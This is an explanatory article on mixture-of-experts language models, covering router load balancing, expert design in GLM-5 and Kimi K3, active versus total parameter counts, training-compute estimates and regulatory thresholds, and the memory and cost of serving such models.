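The router starts training with random weights, so at first it arbitrarily sends more tokens to some experts. Training on a token adjusts only the experts that processed it, so these experts improve faster. The router then sends them even more tokens because they perform better. If nothing interrupts this cycle, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the rest stay undertrained, which wastes most of the model's parameters.

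The Switch Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2021, discouraged this with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

balancing loss = α × *N* × Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch sent to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average gating weight the router gives that expert. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) repeats these definitions. The constant α, 0.01 in the Switch Transformer, sets how much balance matters relative to predicting text well.

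With four experts and one expert per token, perfect balance makes every *f* and *P* equal to 0.25, so the formula gives α × 1. If 70 per cent of tokens and gating weight go to one expert and 10 per cent to each of the others, it gives α × 2.08. If all tokens and gating weight go to one expert, it gives α × 4. Training can adjust *P* smoothly but not *f*, because a token either goes to an expert or does not. The most direct way to reduce the loss is to lower the router's scores for the busiest experts.

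Developers can also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch. The limit is the expert's even share multiplied by a capacity factor. Suppose a batch contains 65,536 tokens and each token uses four of the model's 32 experts. An even share is 8,192 tokens per expert, and a capacity factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 10,240. Tokens above the limit continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

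Limiting how many tokens each expert can accept keeps the work predictable for the hardware, but tokens over the limit miss some processing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5 in short runs, but Mellum2 uses "dropless" routing, which has no limit. Early training steps took about 15 per cent longer than with a factor of 1.5, but the gap shrank as the router learned to spread tokens more evenly.

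A balancing loss also pushes the router away from the experts that would predict the text best. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, mostly avoided this with a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Each expert has an adjustable bias *b*ᵢ. The layer selects experts by score plus bias but computes the gates from the scores alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every expert that received more than an even share of tokens and raises the bias of every expert that received less.

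DeepSeek-V3 changed the biases by 0.001 at a time and froze them for the last 500 billion tokens of training, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026). The model also replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*h*)), which converts each expert's score independently of the others. In the example above, the sigmoid scores of the four experts are 0.881, 0.731, 0.622 and 0.269. If expert 2 receives too many tokens at every step and expert 3 too few, the difference between their biases grows by 0.002 per step. After 55 steps it exceeds the gap between their scores, and the token goes to experts 1 and 3 instead. Their gates, which are computed without the biases, are then 0.586 and 0.414.

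*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports that, in a test with softmax gates, the bias method gave much better balance than a balancing loss and slightly better text prediction. It also reports that softmax suited the method less well, because raising one expert's score changes the softmax values of all the others.

Later developers combined the biases with other methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also uses a balancing loss within each sequence of text. Its developers thought fixed steps could do harm late in training, when the router has largely settled, so they gradually reduced the step size to zero. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that routing occasionally collapsed despite biases and a balancing loss. The team repaired each affected layer by copying in the router and biases of a neighbouring layer that was working well, and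 saw no further collapses.

Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and routes each token to only 16, so an even share for each expert is 1.8 per cent of tokens. Moonshot AI replaced the small fixed steps with a method called Quantile Balancing, which calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores, so developers don't have to tune a step size. The calculation is harder when many processors each see only part of a batch. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) obtained better results by computing quantiles over the whole batch than by averaging each processor's quantiles, though it tested only one model size and ran each method once.

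### From a few large experts to hundreds of small ones

Mixture-of-experts models are older than the transformer. In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network that weighted their outputs. On a vowel-recognition task, the small networks learned to handle different parts of the problem. Every network still ran on every training example, so the method saved no computation.

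Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made the mixture sparse in 2017. They added layers with up to thousands of experts to a recurrent network, the main kind of language model before transformers, and ran only a few experts per input. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. Google's GShard applied the approach to a transformer in 2020, with more than 600 billion parameters and two experts per token. The Switch Transformer simplified this to one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. Google returned to two experts in GLaM (2021), which replaced every other feed-forward block with an MoE layer.

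The French company Mistral popularized the design among open-weight developers in December 2023 with Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. A month later, DeepSeek's DeepSeekMoE paper proposed two changes that most large open-weight models have since adopted in some form.

The first was to divide the experts into smaller ones and use more of them for each token. Splitting each of 16 experts into four gives 64 experts, each a quarter of the original size. If a token uses eight of these instead of two of the originals, the layer stores and uses as many expert parameters as before. But the number of possible combinations of experts rises from 120 to more than 4.4 billion, so the layer can match its processing to the token much more closely.

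DeepSeekMoE also added shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. All text needs some of the same processing, such as basic grammar, and without a shared expert several routed experts might each have to learn it. Shared experts have been less widely accepted than small experts. Beam follows most of DeepSeek's design but has no shared experts, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, lists them as optional in its summary of current practice, while treating small experts as standard.

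The survey describes several other ideas as unsettled, including experts of different sizes, layers with a million experts, and experts in attention as well as feed-forward blocks.

### The design of GLM-5

*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes a fairly typical recent design. The open-weight model, which preceded GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, has three dense layers followed by 75 MoE layers. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed experts. A further layer predicts additional tokens ahead, which speeds up text generation.

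A token's vector in GLM-5 has 6,144 numbers. After attention, the router scores all 256 routed experts and the layer selects eight. Each selected expert turns the 6,144 numbers into 2,048 intermediate ones and then back into 6,144. The shared expert does the same with its own weights. The layer combines the eight routed outputs according to their gates, adds the shared expert's output, and adds the total to the token's vector. Across the 75 layers, a token uses 600 of the 19,200 routed experts.

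Each dense layer has 12,288 intermediate values. The nine experts that a token uses in an MoE layer have 18,432 in total, so the MoE layer does 1.5 times as much feed-forward work per token as a dense layer. It also stores about 43 times as many feed-forward weights.

GLM-5's router probably works much like DeepSeek-V3's. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the previous model used sigmoid gates and balanced the load across experts without an extra loss, and Z.ai kept most of that model's training settings for GLM-5. GLM-4.5 had 89 MoE layers with 160 routed experts each, and its developers chose to use more layers because they had found that this improved reasoning. For GLM-5, they increased the number of experts and reduced the number of layers. Large MoE models spread their experts over many chips, which must exchange tokens at every MoE layer, so fewer layers reduce communication time.

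Kimi K3 uses a more unusual design that shortens the token's vector before it reaches the routed experts. Nvidia proposed this in *LatentMoE* (2026). If the experts work on vectors half as long, each one needs half as many weights and the chips exchange half as much data. The developer can use the savings to double both the number of experts and the number each token uses.

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole calculation for one Kimi K3 layer. The router takes the full vector of 7,168 numbers, adds a bias to each expert's sigmoid score and selects 16 of 896 experts. A separate matrix shortens the vector to 3,584 numbers for those experts. The layer sums their gated outputs, rescales the sum to control its size, and expands it back to 7,168 numbers with another matrix. Two shared experts process the full-length vector in parallel, and the layer adds their output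 at the end.

### Counting total and active parameters

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters largely determine how much computation it does for each token. Anyone can estimate both from the dimensions in a technical report. In GLM-5, one expert has three matrices of 6,144 × 2,048 weights each, or about 37.7 million parameters in total. The parameters in the model's other parts can be counted the same way.

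| Part of GLM-5 | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 37.7 million × 75 layers × 256 stored or 8 used | 724.8 | 22.6 |
| Shared experts | 37.7 million × 75 layers | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Dense feed-forward blocks | 3 × 6,144 × 12,288 × 3 layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Routers | 6,144 × 256 × 75 layers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attention and other parts | What remains of the reported figures | About 16 | About 14 |
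| Reported by Z.ai | | 744 | 40 |

The routed experts make up 97 per cent of the stored parameters but only a little over half of the active ones. Published counts for the same model can differ by a few billion, depending on whether they include the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the one that turns the final vectors into predictions. In GLM-5 these two matrices have about 1.9 billion parameters.

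Every token uses all of the attention parameters and shared experts, so multiplying the total parameter count by the fraction of routed experts each token uses underestimates the number of active parameters. For GLM-5, this calculation gives 8/256 of 744 billion, or 23 billion, which is a little over half the true figure.

The same mistake may explain an early estimate of Kimi K3's active parameters. Before Moonshot published the number, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated it at 50 billion, which is exactly 16/896 of 2.8 trillion. The Moonshot AI model card later gave the number as 104 billion. The dimensions on the card imply that about 49 billion of these are in the routed experts, 12 billion in the shared experts, and about 5 billion in the routers and the matrices that shorten and expand the vectors. Most of the remaining 38 billion are probably in attention.

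Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because it isn't made of eight separate models. The eight experts in each layer share the same attention parameters.

| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
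| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 3.1% |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 256 | 8 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The active share of parameters fell sharply after Mixtral but has not fallen steadily since. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its routed experts than Kimi K2 (1.8 per cent against 2.1) but a larger share of its parameters, because so much of K3 lies outside the routed experts.

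### What experts specialise in

Developers do not assign subjects such as medicine, law or French to the subnetworks called "experts". Researchers who have looked for a division by subject in trained models have mostly not found one.

Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe what hundreds of experts do, based on the passages where each was most active, and then tested the descriptions on new text. They found experts for narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific documents. Such an expert works in only one kind of document, but it doesn't contain the model's knowledge of LaTeX or of science.

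Lasy and colleagues studied what leads the router to choose an expert. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. For each expert in one layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, its features should all fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and 10.8 in OLMoE, an MoE version of OLMo. Random assignment would have given about 16.6, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many different subjects.

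They offer two reasons for this. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute. A single document is mostly about one subject, so when a training batch contains few documents, the router has to spread tokens on the same subject across many experts to keep the load even.

The two studies agree that experts are not subject specialists but disagree about whether one short description can capture what an expert does. Their methods may partly explain the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues chose the passages where an expert had the greatest effect, which could make its work look more uniform than it is. Lasy and colleagues considered everything that predicts an expert's selection, including uses where the expert may contribute little. Their descriptions, which combine several features, predicted when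 gpt-oss-20b would use an expert better than descriptions based on the tokens the expert usually receives (scoring 0.49 versus 0.30), but still left much of the routing unexplained.

The token itself affects which parts of the model process it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the neurons, the individual units inside experts, that OLMoE used for different kinds of text. The overlap between kinds was about 24 per cent for all tokens and 48 per cent for only the tokens that occur in every kind. Some of the apparent specialisation by subject therefore comes from differences in vocabulary. But OLMoE still used different neurons for the same token in different kinds of text, so context matters too.

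Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than Kimi K3. Experts in the largest models could be more specialised, since Herbst and colleagues found that individual neurons had clearer meanings in models that use a smaller share of their experts. But narrower experts need not match academic subjects, and a developer that wanted to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry would probably not find a chemistry expert to leave out.

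## What sparsity changes for training cost and capability

Sparsity lets a large model be trained with much less computation, because computation depends mainly on the active parameters. By a standard estimate, training the base model of GLM-5.3 took about one nineteenth of the computation that a dense model with the same total parameters would have needed for the same text. The dense model would probably have been more capable, though, so the saving at equal quality is smaller. Extra experts also seem to improve a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning.

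### The training-compute rule

The usual estimate of training compute is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training takes *C* ≈ 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. An expert that the router does not select does no arithmetic for that token, so its parameters do not count toward *N*.

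GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. The earlier GLM-5 has nearly the same design. Z.ai said it has 40 billion active parameters, and *GLM-5* reports that it was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. If both figures also hold for the later base model, its training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion).

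| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Dense model of the same total size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 19 |

### What the rule leaves out

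The rule counts the weights in the attention layers but not the work of comparing tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Z.ai trained GLM-5 mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of 32,000, 500 billion in sequences of 128,000 and 50 billion in sequences of 200,000. Based on the model's published dimensions, these comparisons add roughly 13 per cent to the rule's figure for sequences of 4,000 tokens and more than 600 per cent for sequences of 200,000. Over the whole run they add about a quarter, if every token attends to all earlier tokens in its sequence. A dense model with the same attention would need the same comparisons, so including them reduces the ratio from 19 to about 15.

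The rule also leaves out how long the arithmetic takes. The chips in a large cluster spend part of their time exchanging tokens, and they work inefficiently when each expert receives only a few tokens at once. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* warns that beyond some point, making a model sparser reduces the arithmetic without saving time.

Sparsity doesn't reduce the memory needed for training, because the cluster has to store every expert. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), puts the memory for that model's weights and accumulated gradients (the adjustments that training computes) at about 6 terabytes, spread over 256 processors. A developer therefore needs a large, well-connected cluster and can't rent a smaller one for longer instead.

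Failed runs and experiments also use compute. Before training Kimi K2, Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model in which some attention values grew out of control, a problem that can ruin a run. It changed its training method and then trained K2 without any sudden jumps in the loss. The estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations covers only the successful K2 run.

For recent models, the most important omission from the base-model estimate is post-training. GLM-5 went through supervised training on example responses, three stages of reinforcement learning and a final stage in which it learned from its own earlier versions. Moonshot created more than 51 million isolated test environments while training and evaluating Kimi K3, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The estimate is the same for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, even though post-training alone more than doubled the score on ExploitBench, the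 browser-attack test.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 made the low cost of training a sparse model famous. It reports that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total was $5.576 million.

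DeepSeek said that its estimate excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The company multiplied processor-hours by a rental price, so the estimate also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with a finished recipe, but a newcomer without the recipe would have to spend much more.

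The figures can also be used to roughly estimate what other models would cost to train. V3's first training run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which works out to about 340 trillion per second for each processor. At the same speed and rental price, the GLM-5.3 base model would need about 5.5 million processor-hours and cost $11 million, compared with about $210 million for the dense model of the same total size. Z.ai's actual bill depends on its chips and how efficiently it used them.

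Post-training took less than 0.2 per cent of the processor-hours used to train V3. That share is a poor guide to training in 2026, given how much post-training added to GLM-5.3.

### Sparse and dense models at equal quality

Researchers measure the benefit of sparsity by training many small models, fitting a curve to the results and comparing how much computation each design needs to reach the same loss. In 2025, Ludziejewski and colleagues ran more than 280 experiments on models with up to 5 billion total parameters and found that a sparse model can outperform a dense model that uses the same amount of memory if the sparse model trains on enough additional text.

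Tian and colleagues, in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, then tested their fitted curve on a larger pair. After training on the same trillion tokens, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, using about one seventh of the computation. This saving is a better measure of the advantage than the ratio of 19 for GLM-5.3, because the sparse and dense models were about equally good.

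There is also some evidence from larger models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites work on models with more than 50 billion parameters in which sparse designs performed as well as or better than dense ones with the same or less active computation.

Researchers disagree about whether the advantage grows with scale. A common formula for the loss is:

*L* = *A* *N*^−α + *B* *D*^−β + *E*

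The loss falls towards a floor, *E*, as parameters and tokens increase, and the exponents α and β determine how fast. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studies models in which a fraction of the individual weights are zero. In its formula, sparsity multiplies *A* by a constant but does not change the exponents, so the proportional saving is the same for small and large models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives conditions under which adding experts mainly has this kind of effect. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models increased with the computing budget.

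*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits its curve to experiments far smaller than real training runs. Its 150 sparse models have between 0.22 and 79 billion total parameters and up to 2.7 billion active ones. The largest run used 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations, and the estimated training compute for the GLM-5.3 base model is more than 8,000 times as large. The runs used between 11 and 70 training tokens per active parameter, whereas GLM-5 used about 710.

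### Where adding experts stops paying

Moonshot ran experiments before choosing the number of experts for Kimi K2. Each test model used eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, and only the total number of routed experts varied. Moonshot calls the ratio of total to active experts the sparsity, so a model that uses 8 of 64 has a sparsity of 8. Its fitted curves show how much computation each level of sparsity needs to reach the same loss on text withheld from training.

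| Routed experts | Sparsity | Computation needed, relative to Kimi K2's design |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 128 | 16 | 1.39 |
| 256 | 32 | 1.15 |
| 384 | 48 | 1.00 |

Each doubling of the number of experts from 64 to 256 cuts training computation by a little under a fifth but nearly doubles the memory required. Going from 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, to 384, as in Kimi K2, cuts computation by 13 per cent. K2 has 54 per cent more total parameters than V3, mostly because of the additional experts. Moonshot, K2's developer, stopped at 384 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex.

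Earlier work put the limit lower. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Zoph and colleagues that found diminishing returns beyond 256 experts. But the number of experts alone is not a good measure of sparsity. A model that uses one or two of 256 experts, as was usual at the time, is much sparser than Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896.

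Predictions also become less reliable for very sparse models. The formula in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) explained 99 per cent of the variation in the results used to fit it, but only 68 per cent for models with 98 per cent sparsity, which the researchers had held back as a test. Kimi K3 leaves about 98 per cent of its routed experts idle for each token, so developers of models this sparse have particular reason to run their own experiments.

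A shortage of text may also limit the benefits of sparsity. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense and sparse models with about 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, with the sparse models having up to 8.5 billion parameters in total. When training repeated the same data, the sparse models overfitted more: they learned the particular examples at the expense of performance on new text. A small developer that uses sparsity to save computing power might therefore need more fresh text to make full use of its model.

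Moonshot tried to get more out of its training data by having a language model reword it. In a test with an early version of Kimi K2, training for ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while one pass over ten different rewordings gave 28.9 per cent. Both runs used about the same amount of text, so varied wording improved recall without adding parameters.

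### The claim that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient

In its Kimi K3 launch post, Moonshot AI reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, from changes to the architecture together with better training and data recipes. The Decoder reported the claim less carefully, as the architecture giving 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute.

According to Neurohive, the company found that K3's design and training recipe reach the same loss on withheld text as K2's with about 2.5 times fewer operations. Lower loss usually goes with better performance, but not proportionally, so the result does not mean that K3 is 2.5 times as good at anything. The claim also covers only the first training run, not the effects of post-training.

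Greater sparsity probably accounts for little of the gain. By Moonshot's definition, sparsity rose from 48 in K2 to 56 in K3. If the steepest part of K2's curve continued, that change would improve efficiency by only about 5 per cent.

The comparison is also less exact because K3 has a different kind of expert layer. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, points out that K2's routed experts worked on full-length vectors, while K3's work on shortened ones. The sparsity ratio barely changed between the two models, and some of the 2.5-fold gain may come from this new design.

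Another part comes from attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* cites a Moonshot experiment in which a model with this feature matched a standard one with 20 per cent less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. But the feature itself adds about 4 per cent to K3's training compute, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

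If the gains from sparsity and attention residuals multiplied, their combined gain would be about 1.3 times, leaving a factor of 1.9 for everything else. The sources of that remaining gain could include the new expert layers, a cheaper form of attention, better data and better training settings. Moonshot retuned the batch size, learning rate, number of tokens per parameter and model shape for K3. Gains from better tuning help the developer but don't come from sparsity.

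K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, so it needs about 3.2 times as much computation per token and was not cheaper to train. Moonshot used the greater efficiency to build a stronger model. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters but only 49 billion active ones.

### Knowledge and reasoning

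Extra experts give a model more weights to store what it learned, but they do not increase the computation it does on each token. They might therefore help more with recalling facts than with working through a problem. Jelassi and colleagues tested this in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) by increasing the number of experts while holding the active parameters fixed. The models kept getting better at memorising, but their reasoning levelled off.

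The same study gives a mathematical reason, proving that no number of experts of a given width can solve certain problems about networks of connected points, although a slightly wider dense model can solve them easily. The proof concerns a model that answers directly, without first writing out intermediate steps. Writing out those steps adds computation, because the model runs once for every token it writes.

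Writing out reasoning steps may suit sparse models. *Parameters vs FLOPs* compared several dense Qwen1.5 models with a sparse model from the same family. The sparse model gained more accuracy per generated word than expected from dense models with similar active parameters. This is encouraging for models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which reason at length before they answer, but the comparison included only one sparse model.

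Recent large models fit the expected pattern for knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model, unrelated to Kimi K2, with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. It ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It was weaker on a test of factual recall, where the 975-billion-parameter model Inkling was far ahead of the other open models. K2-Horizon did well on a related measure of how rarely a model invents an answer, so a model that knows fewer facts does not necessarily invent more answers.

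The evidence from finished models is less clear for reasoning. K2-Horizon was also well behind GLM-5.2 on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, which might reflect its having fewer active parameters. But Kimi K3, with about 2.6 times GLM-5.2's active parameters, scored only 23.4 per cent on CritPt, while Z.ai reported 20.9 per cent for GLM-5.2 in one place and 16.7 per cent in another. Differences in data and post-training could easily outweigh the effect of active parameters. The controlled experiments are better evidence that experts mainly add knowledge, though they used much smaller models.

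### More publishers, and laws that count compute

Lower training costs allow more organisations to publish strong models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, developed under South Korea's government-backed project to build its own AI. The model has 256 routed experts, up from 192 in the previous version, with no increase in active parameters.

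Withholding weights therefore protects the public for less time, because other groups can train a comparable model sooner, as the Brown students did with GPT-2. Those groups still need a computing cluster, data and a working training recipe, though technical reports such as Moonshot's provide part of the recipe. Closed developers can use sparsity too, so it does not by itself narrow the capability gap between open and closed models.

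Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. A dense model with the total size and training data of GLM-5.3's base would exceed both thresholds. The actual base model's estimated training compute is below both, at 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 8.5 × 10²⁴ including the comparisons between tokens.

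Both laws also count later training, so enough post-training could take GLM-5.3 past the European threshold. Kimi K3 is even closer to that threshold. It has 104 billion active parameters, so under the rule its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2.

Whether a model reaches a compute threshold therefore depends on its active parameters and hardly at all on its total parameters. A developer could double the number of experts with almost no change in estimated compute, although Moonshot's experiments suggest that the model would improve as if it had been trained with about a fifth more compute. General efficiency gains have a larger effect. If K3's recipe really is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, a model trained with it up to the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would match one trained with K2's recipe on 2.5 × 10²⁵.

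## What it takes to run and adapt a large sparse model

A sparse model's computation per token depends on its active parameters, but the machine running it has to store all its parameters, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. GLM-5.3 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 40 billion parameters, yet it needs memory for 753 billion. A cloud company can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of users, but someone who runs the model alone has to pay for all of it, or accept a compressed version or very slow output.

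### Memory for the weights

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up 753 gigabytes. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus a scaling number for each small block of weights. The cloud company Hyperstack added up the files and got 1,560.94 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits for each of the 2.8 trillion parameters.

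Large models usually run on servers with eight linked chips. According to the cloud company AceCloud, such a server has 1.1 terabytes of memory with Nvidia's H200 chips, 1.44 with B200s and 2.3 with the newer B300s.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Bits per weight | Size of weights | Share of an H200 server's memory | Share of a B300 server's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
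| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | About 4.5 | 65 GB | 6% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 18 billion | 8 | 321 GB | 28% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 8 | 753 GB | 67% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | About 4.5 | 1,561 GB | 138% | 68% |

Kimi K3 needs two servers with H200 or B200 chips. It "can barely fit" on one B300 server, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The weights fill only about two thirds of that server's memory, but the server also needs room for its calculations and for a record of every conversation in progress. A user who ran K3 on 16 H200s reported on Hugging Face that each chip held 103 gigabytes of weights and had 8 gigabytes left for conversations. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens across all users, less than a third of the million tokens K3 can accept in a single conversation.

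The smaller models fit on much less hardware. gpt-oss-120b runs on one 80-gigabyte chip. Helix (2026) ran a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash on four RTX PRO 6000 chips the day after its release. It ran at 63.7 tokens per second for a single request, but Helix did not consider the software ready for production.

### Why busy hosts pay less per token

To generate a token, a chip has to read the active weights from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Hosts process requests in batches so that a server can read a weight once and use it for several requests.

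Sparse models need larger batches than dense ones to benefit from batching. In a dense model, 64 requests share every weight the server reads. In Kimi K3, if tokens chose experts evenly and independently, 64 tokens would use about 613 of a layer's 896 experts, and each would process only 1.7 tokens on average. A service busy enough to have 4,096 requests at once would use all the experts, and each would process about 73 tokens.

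Large hosts spread the experts over many chips. With 16 chips, each can hold 56 of the 896 experts in a layer. The chips send each token to the chips that hold its experts, then collect the results. Total output is high, but according to vLLM, the network between the chips can limit each user's speed. A host can instead split the calculations within each layer across all the chips. Individual users then get faster answers, but the server has less usable memory for conversations and produces less in total.

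Openzeka (2026), a distributor of Nvidia hardware, measured the effect of batching on one B300 server. Kimi K3 generated 101 tokens per second for a single user. With 64 simultaneous users, it generated 27 per second for each, or 1,759 in total, about 17 times as many. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists a retail price of $3.00 per chip-hour, so the eight-chip server would cost $24 an hour to rent. At that price, a million output tokens would cost about $66 with one user and $3.80 with 64. Real costs will differ because Openzeka used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens.

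SemiAnalysis used a more realistic workload, in which the models act as coding agents. Its cost figures below assume a large cloud company that owns its B300 chips, at $2.26 per chip-hour. The GLM-5.3 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300*.

| Speed for each user | GLM-5.3, tokens per second per chip | GLM-5.3, cost per million tokens | Kimi K3, tokens per second per chip | Kimi K3, cost per million tokens |
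|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second | 34,534 | $0.018 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| 100 tokens per second | 20,709 | $0.030 | 4,051 | $0.15 |
| 200 tokens per second | 9,558 | $0.066 | 2,027 | $0.31 |

These costs cover only the hardware. They also count input and output tokens together, and coding agents read far more tokens than they write, so the figures are not comparable with Z.ai's API prices. By these figures, quadrupling each user's speed makes a token three to four times as expensive.

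Kimi K3 has 2.6 times as many active parameters as GLM-5.3, but at 50 tokens per second a chip handled 5.7 times as many tokens with GLM-5.3 as with K3. Better software may explain part of the gap, because SemiAnalysis tested K3 in August, within three weeks of the release of its weights, and GLM-5.3 between October and December.

Speculative decoding can speed up generation for a single user. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. In vLLM's tests on 16 chips, this raised Kimi K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Openzeka measured an increase from 101 to 188 for one user. But with 64 users, the method reduced each user's speed from 27 to 11, because checking the predictions took up capacity that other requests needed.

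### Fitting a model onto smaller machines

People who cannot afford such a server can shrink the model or keep most of it in cheaper memory. The most common method is quantization. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers a "2-bit" version of GLM-5.3 that takes up 239 gigabytes and runs on a desktop Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory. This version averages about 2.5 bits per weight, so some parts of the model must be stored at higher precision.

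Unsloth measures how much compression degrades a model by top-1 accuracy, which is roughly how often the compressed model's top-ranked next token matches the original's. This is about 81 per cent for the 2-bit version of GLM-5.3 and 76 per cent for the 1-bit version. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Unsloth reports 87 per cent at 3 bits and 71 per cent at 1 bit. The 1-bit version of Flash takes up 93 gigabytes, small enough to fit in the 128 gigabytes of the single desktop machine that Morishige (2026) set out to use in *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash*.

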